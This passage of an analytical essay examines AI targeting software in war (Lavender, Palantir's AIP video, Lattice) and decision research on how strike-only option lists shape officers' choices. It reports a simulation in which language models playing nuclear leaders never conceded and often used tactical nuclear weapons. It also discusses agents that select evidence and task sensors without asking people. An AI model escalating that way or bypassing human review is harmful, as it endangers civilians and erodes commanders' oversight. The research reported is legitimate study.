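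A lecture from February 2023, before the war, makes the broadest of these denials hard to accept as worded. A colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told an audience at Tel Aviv University that during the 2021 fighting his team had used machine learning to find members of armed groups by looking for people who resembled known members. He also said people made the final decisions. The lecture supports Abraham's account of the method but does not confirm his account of the 20-second checks or the numbers from 2023.

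No screenshot of Lavender is public, so outsiders don't know what appeared beside a name. Reviewers could reportedly approve or reject a person, and approval reportedly led to an air strike. Calling this review a rubber stamp is an inference from the speed of the checks. The inference is strong if the 20-second figure is typical, but it rests on a few people's memories of a few weeks. Capture was also barely possible before Israeli ground troops entered most of Gaza.

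### Palantir's three courses of action

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) is the only one of these systems whose complete sequence of screens can be seen publicly, in a promotional video from April 2023. The platform connects a language model to an organisation's own data. In the video, the software alerts a fictional officer in eastern Europe that enemy equipment is gathering. He types questions, and the software estimates what kind of unit it is. He asks for better pictures, the software sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the drone's video shows a T-80 tank.

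He then asks the software to generate three courses of action to target the equipment. It offers attacks by an F-16, by long-range artillery, and by a ground team with Javelin anti-tank missiles. He sends all three to his commander, who chooses. The software later plans the ground team's route and assigns jammers to the enemy's communications.

All three courses of action were ways to attack, so the commander received a strike-only list. But the officer had already limited the request to attacks by asking for options "to target" the tank, so a plan to leave it alone would not have answered him. The video also shows two actions that are not strikes, the drone flight and the jamming. Both are available on request at any time, but the commander isn't offered either as an alternative to a strike. The drone flight comes before the decision to attack, and the jamming supports the attack afterwards.

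The video is an advertisement with an invented scenario, and neither Palantir nor the armed forces have shown that any unit received options in that form. Palantir's page for another product, MetaConstellation, suggests how much the user's instructions matter. According to Wood and colleagues, MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and other sensor data and sends an alert when a condition set by the user is met. The alert doesn't offer a set of options, and the user's response depends on other systems and people.

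The clearest documented option other than a strike comes from Lattice, a battle-management platform sold by Palantir's competitor Anduril, an American defence company. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, notes from Anduril's own description that Lattice can recommend sending a drone to collect more information when the incoming data are poor or the system's confidence is low. In Palantir's video, the software doesn't suggest the drone flight. Proposing longer observation is therefore technically feasible, and a company already advertises it. But Lattice makes this recommendation when the identification is uncertain. An officer may also want to keep watching a target that everyone has identified correctly, such as a pickup carrying rockets that will drive to a larger store of them. Anduril's description doesn't cover that case.

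### When a language model drafts the options

In the Palantir video, a language model drafted a list of three options. Researchers have since tested language models at both drafting options and choosing among them, always in simulations. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had a language model write courses of action for battles in the video game StarCraft II. The model received the mission, the terrain and the units, and a human commander could ask for changes. The mission was to cross a river, destroy the hostile forces and seize an objective on the other side, so every draft was a plan of attack. A human staff given the same mission statement would also have planned an attack.

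In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models could choose from much more than strikes, with actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions gave ground to the other side, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of the eight in any game, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games.

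If that carried over to real staff work, adding alternatives to a menu would not be enough when a language model does the choosing. But the eight unused options were concessions, not waiting or watching, and the models did sometimes step down to a lower level of violence. The time limit also made a large difference to at least one model, OpenAI's, which was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew the game was about to end. Payne's models played each other, so his games don't show whether human players would have conceded more often.

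Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models play the same scenario. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed clearly on particular actions. The study used older models and a different scenario from Payne's, so the two results can't be compared directly. They do suggest that researchers shouldn't attribute an aggressive choice to the model itself until they know what people choose when given the same options.

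The Pentagon was also planning for software that does more than draft. Its AI strategy of January 2026 promises AI agents, software that plans and carries out several steps by itself, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language instead of "clicking through menus". An officer could type "keep watching the warehouse" and the software would arrange it. She wouldn't have to choose from a list, but the software also wouldn't remind her of options she hadn't thought of.

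Davidovic argues that agents of this kind remove human judgement earlier, when they select the data that people reason about. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police passed on a witness and a matching gun but left out the video that gave him an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the mistake. Davidovic thinks a commander's final approval likewise explains little about why a strike happened if an agent chose the evidence. She adds that no public evidence shows that Lattice runs on language-model agents, and that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such uses.

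Commanders have always relied on analysts who leave out most of the material, but Davidovic argues that an AI agent is different because it reinterprets its instructions as conditions change, sets its own intermediate goals and draws on its memory of earlier cases, all too fast for a person to follow. Supervising it would take another agent, and the human would then be judging that agent's work rather than the evidence. This argument is convincing for a busy operations centre. It is weaker for a target planned over weeks, when analysts could review what the agent discarded if it had been kept.

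Her paper is about data, but one of her examples also affects the options. When an agent's confidence is too low to recommend a target, it can send another sensor to look again without asking anyone. The longer observation then happens inside the software, and the officer first sees the pickup when the agent's confidence is high enough to recommend it as a target. The agent might watch for longer than a tired officer would have, but it would decide when to stop, and it would stop once it had identified the vehicle, even if there was more to learn by following it.

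## Do people choose options that nobody has put in front of them?

The best evidence on whether people choose options that nobody has shown them comes from studies of shoppers, students and managers. Marketing researchers took an early interest because a customer who likes a product won't buy it if she doesn't think of it. They describe choice as having two stages. A person first forms a consideration set, usually a handful of options, and then picks the one she likes best. An officer who orders an air strike instead of sending the patrol that could stop the lorry may have compared the two and preferred the strike, or may never have thought of the patrol.

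*Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (Nedungadi, 1990) reported two experiments that tried to change the first stage without affecting the second. Nedungadi made some brands easier to remember, then measured which brands people recalled, considered and chose, and how they rated them. Easier recall changed what people chose even though their ratings stayed the same. Prompting people with a minor brand in a small part of the market also made them more likely to remember the leading brand in that part, much as the name of a local sandwich shop might remind someone of a sandwich chain. If that carries over to an operations centre, a screen that offers to jam a radio might also remind the officer that she could broadcast a warning.

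Nedungadi's shoppers chose from memory. He concluded that a shopper who buys a brand this way must have recalled it and failed to recall any brand she would have liked better. The officer has to remember the patrol but can see the pickup. That probably puts the patrol at a greater disadvantage than a forgotten brand, though Nedungadi's experiments don't measure how much greater.

John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt gave a different reason for small consideration sets in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (1990). In their model, a person considers another option only if the expected improvement in her final choice outweighs the effort of thinking the option through. Suppose the officer rates the best of the three strikes at 60 out of 100. She thinks the patrol has a one in ten chance of rating 90 and would otherwise rate below the strike. Considering the patrol would then improve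 her choice by 3 points on average (a tenth of 30). If she has to make three telephone calls to find out where the patrol is, and she rates that effort at 5 points, she sensibly leaves the patrol out. If the screen shows its position and travel time, the effort might fall to 1 point, and she considers it.

*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment on choices between lotteries whose results fit this account. As lotteries became easier to consider, the estimated number that people considered grew. Some lotteries also drew more attention than others.

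The officer in Hauser and Wernerfelt's model knows that the patrol exists and decides not to look into it, whereas Nedungadi's shoppers had forgotten the brand. A reminder would help an officer who has forgotten the patrol, but it would do little for one who remembers it and doesn't want to make three telephone calls.

### The arithmetic of an overlooked option

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, turned the two stages into a formula. Each option has an attention probability, written γ, which is the chance that the person considers it. She then chooses the option she likes best among those she has considered. So she chooses an option only if she notices it and overlooks everything she would have preferred:

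p(a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b that she prefers to a

Suppose the officer would most like to keep watching the warehouse, then to strike the pickup, then to strike the van. This example leaves out the lorry to keep the sums short. Both vehicles are on her screen, and she notices each 90% of the time. Watching isn't on the screen, and she thinks of it 20% of the time, so she keeps watching on 20% of nights. She strikes the pickup when she notices it and hasn't thought of watching, which is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. She strikes the van when she notices it but has missed both of the others, which is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 7.2%. Now suppose the screen also lists "keep watching", and she notices it as often as she notices the vehicles.

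| What happens | Watching unlisted (γ = 0.2) | Watching listed (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps watching | 20% | 90% |
| She strikes the pickup | 72% | 9% |
| She strikes the van | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| She notices no option | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Strikes fall from 79.2% of nights to 9.9%, even though her preferences are the same in both columns. Someone who saw only her decisions in the first column would probably conclude that she preferred striking.

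The result depends heavily on what she wants. If she would rather strike the pickup than keep watching, she strikes it on 90% of nights whether or not the screen lists watching. Listing it raises watching from 2% of nights to 9%, and almost all of the increase comes from nights when she would otherwise have chosen the van. An officer whose orders have persuaded her that the pickup must be hit will therefore change her choices very little when the screen lists another option, while one who has doubts may change them a great deal. An experiment on officers who all want to strike could correctly find that the list has almost no effect on them and still be a poor guide to other officers.

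Researchers can in principle infer preferences and attention from choices. The preference test in the 2012 working paper *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti) is to remove an option and see whether people choose the others more often. If the officer watches just as often after the van disappears, she prefers watching to striking the van. If she strikes the van more often once watching is impossible, that also suggests she prefers watching.

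Attention is harder to recover, and their method relies on the occasions when a person chooses nothing. Their examples are walking away from a shop and running out of time on a chess move. Suppose the officer faces pairs of options over many nights. She notices neither option on 8% of nights when the pair is watching and the pickup, 8% when it is watching and the van, and 1% when it is the pickup and the van. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.64, and the square root, 0.8, is the chance that she overlooks watching. Her attention to it is therefore 0.2, the number the example began with. The method needs a great many repeated choices, which a simulator could supply but a war could not. It also needs a record that distinguishes an officer who decided to watch from one who let the time run out, and a log entry of "no strike" could mean either.

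The 0.2 and the 0.9 are invented, and the size of the drop in strikes depends almost entirely on them. The model also doesn't explain how a display affects attention, because it assumes that each person has a fixed chance of considering each option, whatever else is available. Manzini and Mariotti call this a substantive assumption and cite some support from research on product brands, but it looks doubtful for an operations centre. Three vehicles marked as urgent might well make the officer less likely to think of the patrol, and a fourth might reduce that chance further. Yet they show that if attention can vary from menu to menu without any limit, the model fits every possible set of choices and so can't explain any of them.

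*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) takes a middle position. It assumes only that consideration sets compete for a person's attention, so removing an option from the menu never makes her less likely to consider a set that didn't include it. Under this assumption, adding vehicles to the menu can make her less likely to consider the patrol. The drawback is that her choices sometimes reveal only part of her preferences, or very little of them.

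### Thinking of an option unaided

Attention of 0.2 for an unlisted option may sound pessimistic. Charles Gettys and colleagues tested how well people come up with options in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987). They gave students open-ended problems, such as a university's shortage of parking, and asked for possible actions. Individual lists were far shorter than the list the researchers could assemble from everybody's answers, and people missed good actions as well as eccentric ones. They also thought their lists were more complete than they were. (People may misjudge how likely an unlisted cause or event is in a similar way, though that is an error about probabilities and this one is about what to do.)

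Students given a parking problem have little at stake and no training in parking. In a 1995 study of chess, Gary Klein and colleagues found that the first moves players thought of were much better than legal moves picked at random. But a chess player sees the whole board, and nothing on it marks some moves as approved, so the result may not apply to an officer looking at three ranked vehicles.

Managers also tend to consider few options. Paul Nutt, who studied decisions in organisations for decades, found that many organisations considered a single option and asked only whether to adopt it. Chip and Dan Heath, in *Decisive* (2013), report figures from his 1993 study of 168 decisions. Only 29% involved more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to adopt a single option failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% for the others. That gap doesn't show that the extra alternatives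 caused the better results, because organisations with more time, money or competent managers may both consider more options and carry out their choices better.

Nutt's distinction also doesn't fit strike-only lists well. A manager deciding whether to buy a particular computer system at least considers not buying it. The officer has three options, so her decision would count among the better ones, but all three are strikes and the list doesn't include choosing none of them. Adding a fourth vehicle would improve her score by Nutt's measure without helping her think of the patrol.

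Shane Frederick, Nathan Novemsky and colleagues came closer to the officer's problem in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009). An opportunity cost is the value of what a person gives up by choosing something else. The researchers asked students to imagine a chance to buy an entertaining video for $14.99. One group could buy it or not buy it, and 75% chose to buy. For another group, the "not buy" option added that they would keep the $14.99 for other purchases, and 55% chose to buy. Students presumably knew this without being reminded, yet the reminder lowered the share who bought by 20 percentage points. A later review of many such experiments by Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023) found a smaller average effect, so 20 points is probably a high estimate.

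The officer's "next" button resembles "not buy" because it leaves out what she would keep by turning the strike down, such as a drone over the warehouse and perhaps a view of where the rockets go at dawn. If the student results carry over, officers would approve fewer strikes when the button reads "next: keep the drone here until daylight" than when it reads "next", even if they already know the drone is there. But an officer may gain nothing by declining a strike, whereas a student who keeps $14.99 can certainly spend it, so a label that always promised useful intelligence would mislead her toward declining.

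### Did she overlook it or dislike it?

Some critics doubt that estimated consideration sets measure attention. Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, point out that shoppers asked what they considered tend to name the products they were most likely to buy and leave out those they thought about and dismissed. Other researchers count every brand a household bought during the previous year as its consideration set, which also favours the brands it likes. The resulting set partly reflects the person's preferences, so a researcher who treats it as a record of attention will conclude that people forgot products they actually disliked.

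The error also distorts estimates of what people value. Carson and Louviere show that analysing only the considered options makes the features that drive choice look less important than they are. For example, interviewers might ask officers which strikes they seriously considered, then estimate from their choices among those strikes how much the risk to civilians matters to them. Officers who had immediately ruled out the strikes most dangerous to civilians might not mention them. The remaining strikes would all look fairly safe, and the officers would seem to care less about civilians than they do.

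Studies that ask officers after a decision which options they considered have a serious problem, because an officer who thought of the patrol for two seconds and rejected it may forget to mention it. The researchers would then count her among those who never thought of it. Tracking her eyes wouldn't settle the matter either. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a 2011 eye-tracking experiment as evidence that people don't attend to everything on offer, but eye tracking can only record attention to things on the screen, and the patrol isn't there.

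The problem is less severe if researchers randomly assign officers to screens with or without "keep watching", because differences in taste then average out between the groups. The new button could still change choices in two ways. It might remind an officer of an option she already favoured, or she might take it as a hint that her commander approves of watching, which would change her preference as well as her attention. Nedungadi's method handles this reasonably well because he measured people's evaluations separately from their choices. Researchers could ask officers to rate watching, capture and a strike for the same warehouse. If the ratings matched across the groups but the choices did not, the most likely cause would be the missing option.

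### Two recent experiments with AI

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, make a claim close to the worry about strike-only lists. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1, and box B holds either $3 or nothing. Participants can take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told some of them that an AI system had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in box B only if it expected them to leave box A. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B.

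In the first of four studies (1,305 participants in total), 41% took only box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, over 40% gave up the certain dollar with the AI, compared with about 15% with a random device. None of the studies involved a real prediction. Even after five rounds in which the AI had always predicted "both boxes", 31% of participants still took only box B.

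The measurements don't fully support the word "narrow" in the title. The game has four possible combinations of prediction and choice, and Naito and Shirado argue that people who take only box B have in effect reduced them to the two in which the prediction comes true. But these people could have pictured all four and judged the other two unlikely. The researchers asked how accurate participants thought the AI was, not which outcomes they had imagined, and people who took one box rated it about as accurate as people who took both. In a third study, with written scenarios about job interviews and phone plans, a human expert's prediction moved choices somewhat more than an AI's did, so the effect isn't limited to AI predictions.

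Every participant had both choices throughout, so the study can't show what happens when one is removed. Its predictions were also about the participants' own behaviour, whereas the output of targeting software is about other people. An officer might come to feel that a system can already predict she will approve the strike, particularly if it showed her how often she had approved similar ones, but that would need a separate test.

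*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, the cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy. They then usually saw an answer said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their own. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

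On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets switched to wrong answers less often, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets also did much better than the public in the practice rounds, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly.

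The important limitation for strike-only lists is that cadets had to call each aircraft friendly or enemy. They couldn't ask for a second look, wait for a radio reply or decline to answer, and they didn't decide whether to shoot. Kahn and colleagues also note that they couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. An officer who doesn't send the patrol because there is no button for it would be making that kind of error.

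Researchers could get closer with a modest change to the task. They could give half the cadets a third button that adds ten seconds with the aircraft, and see how many mistaken "enemy" calls disappear. That would measure the effect of listing an alternative. To find out whether cadets think of one unaided, the researchers would have to grant any request for more time without telling the cadets that they could ask.

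## Do people notice what a list leaves out?

An officer who doesn't think of the patrol might still suspect that her screen is incomplete and look for what it lacks. Researchers can test this more easily with beliefs than with actions, because probabilities have to add up to 100%. If they delete half the possible causes from a list, the probability of "something else" should rise by an amount they can calculate.

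### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism), with more detailed causes under each. The seventh branch, "all other problems", was a packed category, meaning a catch-all that names no particular possibility. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

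Other participants got a tree with three of the named branches missing. A car can still have a faulty ignition when the diagram doesn't mention it, so the share that the first group gave to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it didn't.

| Participants and missing branches | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have been on the pruned tree | What it was |
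|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people; no starting, ignition or vandalism | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Lay people; no battery, fuel or engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or vandalism | 6% | 44% | 22% |

In the top row, only about a sixth of the probability that should have moved did so, and the rest went to the branches that were still visible. The battery's probability, for example, rose from 26% to 43%, although nobody had learned anything new about batteries. Experienced garage mechanics did better than lay people looking at the same pruned tree, but they still moved only about two-fifths of what they should have, even though they know that cars have ignition systems.

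The groups' estimates were inconsistent, but the comparison doesn't show which group was right. Nobody checked the estimates against garage records, and the full tree could have made people overrate obscure causes. Fischhoff and colleagues also tried drawing participants' attention to what the tree might be missing, but this helped only partly.

People may have kept the "other" branch small because they trusted the tree, reasonably assuming that an expert would have included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by changing how credible the cover story was. They also tested two rival explanations. The first, availability, is that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't name. Russo and Kolzow measured this by having participants generate causes. The second, ambiguity, is that people think of a cause but file it under a remaining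 branch, as someone might put a loose cable under "battery" if the "starting system" branch has been removed. They measured this by having participants sort causes into categories.

Participants generally had trouble thinking of what was missing, and unclear categories made this worse. The tree's credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree looked like. A warning on the officer's screen that the list may be incomplete would therefore probably do little, because the difficulty is remembering the missing items. But a target list that a board has validated carries more authority than a diagram in a psychology experiment, so trust could matter more to the officer than it did to these participants.

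### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. When someone judges whether A or its alternative B is true, the theory gives:

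P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Their central assumption is that unpacking a description, or naming the possibilities inside it, generally adds support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them take the remembered ones more seriously.

Suppose the officer is judging the pickup beside the warehouse, and "hostile" has a support of 6 in her mind. If the only alternative on the screen is "not hostile", with a support of 2, she puts the chance that the pickup is hostile at 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. Now suppose the screen shows the same drone footage but names four innocent explanations: a family leaving before the fighting gets worse, a trader on his way to market, fishermen collecting ice, and aid workers moving food. If each has a support of 1.5, their total is 6, and her estimate falls to 6 / (6 + 6), or 50%.

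The theory doesn't imply that 50% is the better estimate. Somebody could also unpack "hostile" into a rocket crew, fighters changing position and a delivery of ammunition. If each of those had a support of 3, the officer's estimate would rise back to 9 / (9 + 6), or 60%. If records showed that three in four such pickups had been carrying weapons, the bare screen would have produced the most accurate of the three estimates. So whoever decides how finely to divide each side has some control over the officer's confidence, and a designer who wanted fewer strikes could abuse that control as easily as one who wanted more.

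Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, examined how much support alternatives lose when they are packed together instead of named. In the example, the four innocent explanations have a support of 6 when the screen names them and 2 when it doesn't, so packing keeps a third of their support. Koehler and colleagues argue that this fraction shrinks as the case for the main suspicion grows, because people with a strong suspect don't bother to think through the others. They model the fraction as 1 − b × s(A), where b is a constant and s(A) is the support for the main suspicion. In the example s(A) is 6, so a fraction of one third makes b one ninth.

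If an intercepted call then raises the support for "hostile" to 7.5, the fraction falls to one sixth. Support for "not hostile" drops from 2 to 1, although nothing has made the innocent explanations less likely in themselves, and the officer's estimate rises to 7.5 / 8.5, or 88%. With the four explanations named, it would be 7.5 / 13.5, or 56%. The gap between the two screens grows from 25 points to about 33. If this model carries over to targeting, packing distorts judgement most for the vehicles that software is most likely to nominate.

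The evidence for it comes from milder settings. In one experiment, 115 students and staff at Stanford University guessed a student's main subject from a course the student had taken. The possible subjects were economics, political science, psychology and sociology, and participants rated each one separately against the chance of some other subject. The four ratings should have added up to 100%, but 108 of the 115 people gave totals above that. The totals were higher for a course that fitted all four subjects, such as statistics, than for one that fitted none well, such as modern physics. The model also fitted another experiment by the same researchers, in which participants judged the guilt of suspects in crime stories, a task closer to the officer's.

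### Doctors and "none of the above"

Professional training does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list, and they gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%, although the doctors in both groups presumably knew about appendicitis. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

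In the same paper, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to more than ten years of life. The average estimates added up to 164%. When 149 medical students instead each estimated the probability of either survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. People therefore exaggerate an outcome's probability when the alternative lumps several possibilities together, rather than whenever they are asked to judge one.

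Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) offered a rival explanation for results like these, arguing that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. "None of the above" was one of three categories on the short medical list, so an equal division would give it 33%. On the long list, it and the three added diagnoses made up four of six categories, or 67%, which is very close to what the doctors said. Perhaps some of them had considered appendicitis all along and were influenced by the number of lines on the form. On this account, adding four innocent explanations would lower the officer's estimate of "hostile" whether or not the explanations are any good.

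### When naming a possibility backfires

Under support theory, naming possibilities should never make a category seem less likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found that it can. They described an eight-year-old girl who loves her stuffed animals, and asked some of their 162 students how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across items like this one, the plain version averaged 56.2. Naming a typical example, like tarantulas, made no real difference (57.3). Naming an unlikely one, like horses, lowered the average to 44.6.

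The result for unlikely examples is called superadditivity, because people judge the whole category more probable when the question doesn't name its parts. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people take a category to mean its typical members, so naming a typical example adds nothing, while naming an unlikely one lowers the category's probability. When participants only memorised the unlikely examples beforehand, their judgements hardly changed, so the examples had to be part of the question to have this effect.

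A badly chosen example may therefore be worse than none. If the officer's screen read "not hostile (for example, wedding guests)" at two in the morning, she could be more confident that the pickup is hostile than if it read only "not hostile."

These findings don't contradict the doctors' results, because the tasks differ. The doctors gave each diagnosis its own number, and the numbers added up to more than the packed category had received. The students gave one number to a whole category whose wording changed. Hadjichristidis and colleagues say that the increase from rewording a category is not robust, and they point out that supporters of the theory had predicted it three times and found it twice. The fault-tree study fits this distinction fairly well, since adding detail beneath the branches had small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people give it more weight. An officer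 who has to estimate each innocent explanation separately will probably be influenced more than one who reads them in a caption.

The studies also disagree about whether judgements of two complementary possibilities add up to exactly 100%, as support theory says they should. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) in which they added up to less. So the formula is a useful description of many judgements but doesn't hold for all of them, and the 50% and 88% in the pickup example illustrate the formula rather than predict what officers would say.

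### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The studies described so far used questionnaires. Breast screening provides evidence about people looking for something real with a machine's help. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The person reading the mammogram still has the whole image and can examine the unmarked areas.

Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 60 cases to 20 readers with the software's output and to another 19 readers without it. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software was wrong about an unusually large share of the cancers. The two groups differed most on cancers that the software had left unmarked. Readers working alone spotted about 46% of these, and readers with the software about 21%. Some readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing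 was there, or searched less carefully because they expected marks to guide them.

The two groups were different people, which weakens the comparison a little, and no clinic would buy software that failed this often. But Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) later studied routine screening of more than 300,000 women in the United States and found no overall benefit from computer-aided detection. Radiologists who worked both with and without it caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

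Newer systems are much better than that software. In 2025 Jessie Gommers and colleagues published an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without a modern AI system. With the system, the radiologists were more accurate, looked directly at a smaller part of each breast, and spent longer on the areas that contained cancer. This is a good way to read a mammogram when the system's marks are right, but a radiologist who examines less of the image has less chance of finding something that the system missed.

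The best test of the overall effect is a Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, with more than 100,000 women. An AI system scored each scan, and one radiologist instead of two read the scans with lower scores. In 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women with AI, and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. These include cancers that the screening had overlooked. The difference could be chance, but a large increase in missed cancers looks unlikely. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%.

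The 2004 result is therefore a poor guide to AI's overall effect on screening today. But MASAI doesn't show how readers did on the cancers that the system scored as low risk, compared with how they would have done alone. A system can improve average results and still make people worse at catching its mistakes. In targeting, where outcomes are much harder to check than in medicine, those missed mistakes could go unnoticed for a long time.

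### From missing explanations to missing actions

The closest military parallel to an unmarked cancer is an unmarked family in the building next to the warehouse, which a careful officer could find in the footage. The footage doesn't show the option of sending a patrol instead. The mechanics and doctors were judging what was true, but an officer with a strike-only list also has to think of actions the list leaves out.

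One result does connect beliefs to actions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 43-year-old woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes, compared with 32% when it also named a brain infection, bleeding around the brain and other serious possibilities. A scan is a way of finding out more before deciding on treatment, so ordering one is somewhat like keeping the drone over the warehouse. Officers who saw innocent explanations for the pickup might be more willing to keep watching.

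But the question named the scan, so the students didn't have to think of it themselves. An officer who becomes less sure about the pickup still sees only three strikes on the screen. She may press "next", phone to ask for the drone, or approve the van because it now looks safer. Naming more explanations also won't help when the software has identified the pickup correctly and the better choice is to follow it.

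Actions are also harder to test because their merits don't have to add up to 100%. Researchers could get round this by asking officers for the probability that each action is the best. One group would see nine possible actions for the warehouse, three of them strikes. Another group would see the three strikes and "some other action". If the first group gave the six non-strike actions a total of 45%, the second should give "some other action" about 45% too. An answer of 15% would show the same insensitivity to missing options that people showed with the fault trees.

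Even that test would probably make a real strike-only screen look better than it is. Every pruned car tree kept a branch for "all other problems", which reminded participants that there were other causes, whereas the officer's screen has no line for other actions.

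## What changes when people may choose none or decide later?

Suppose the officer's screen gains a fourth line, "none of these for now". This deferral option would explicitly let her choose nothing on the list or decide later. She could answer that none of the three vehicles is worth a strike tonight, though the new line wouldn't send the patrol or keep the drone over the warehouse. Researchers have offered shoppers, doctors and witnesses to staged crimes a similar option. It prevents some mistakes, but it also lets people avoid decisions they could have made.

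### Lineups without the culprit

A police lineup contains one suspect and fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, the right answer is "none of them", but a witness who assumes the culprit must be there will look for the person most like him. A strike-only list creates a similar problem when the right answer is to strike nothing. When researchers test lineups with staged crimes, they also know which answer is correct, unlike in shopping studies.

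Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine published the best-known experiment in 1981. Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors* recounts that a man entered a lecture hall, argued heatedly with the instructor and committed an act of vandalism. Over the next three evenings, 100 witnesses viewed live lineups. Some heard instructions implying that the vandal was there and that they should pick him out. Others heard that he might be absent and had the option of saying so. In each group, some witnesses saw a lineup that included the vandal and others saw one that did not.

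| What witnesses did | Instructions implied a choice | Instructions allowed "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal present: picked him | 75% | 83% |
| Vandal present: picked someone else | 25% | 0% |
| Vandal present: picked nobody | 0% | 17% |
| Vandal absent: picked an innocent person | 78% | 33% |

When the vandal was absent, witnesses who were allowed to answer "none" were less than half as likely to pick an innocent man. A third of them still picked one, even though they had been warned that the vandal might be absent. When he was present, correct identifications rose from 75% to 83%, but a difference that size could easily be chance in groups this small. In the other group, about a fifth refused to pick anyone although their instructions pushed them to, so some people will decline to choose even when they aren't offered that option. The experiment changed the warning and the permitted answers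 together, so it can't show how well a "none" button would work without a warning.

In 1993 the psychologist Gary Wells reported an experiment that helps to explain why a warning isn't enough. He showed lineups to 200 witnesses of a staged crime and warned them all that the culprit might be absent. When the culprit was in a row of six, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. Wells showed other witnesses the same row without the culprit. If people had compared each face only with their memory, those who would have recognised him should have picked nobody, raising that share from 21% to about 75%. It rose only to 32%, because most of those who would have picked the culprit chose one of the remaining five instead.

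Wells called this relative judgement, meaning that witnesses pick whoever in the row looks most like the culprit. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, treated it as a main theme in their advice to police and recommended telling witnesses that the culprit might not be there. Software that always fills three lines can produce the same error. If the pickup drives away, the lorry moves to the top of the list, though it is no more likely to carry rockets than before.

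### What does the warning cost?

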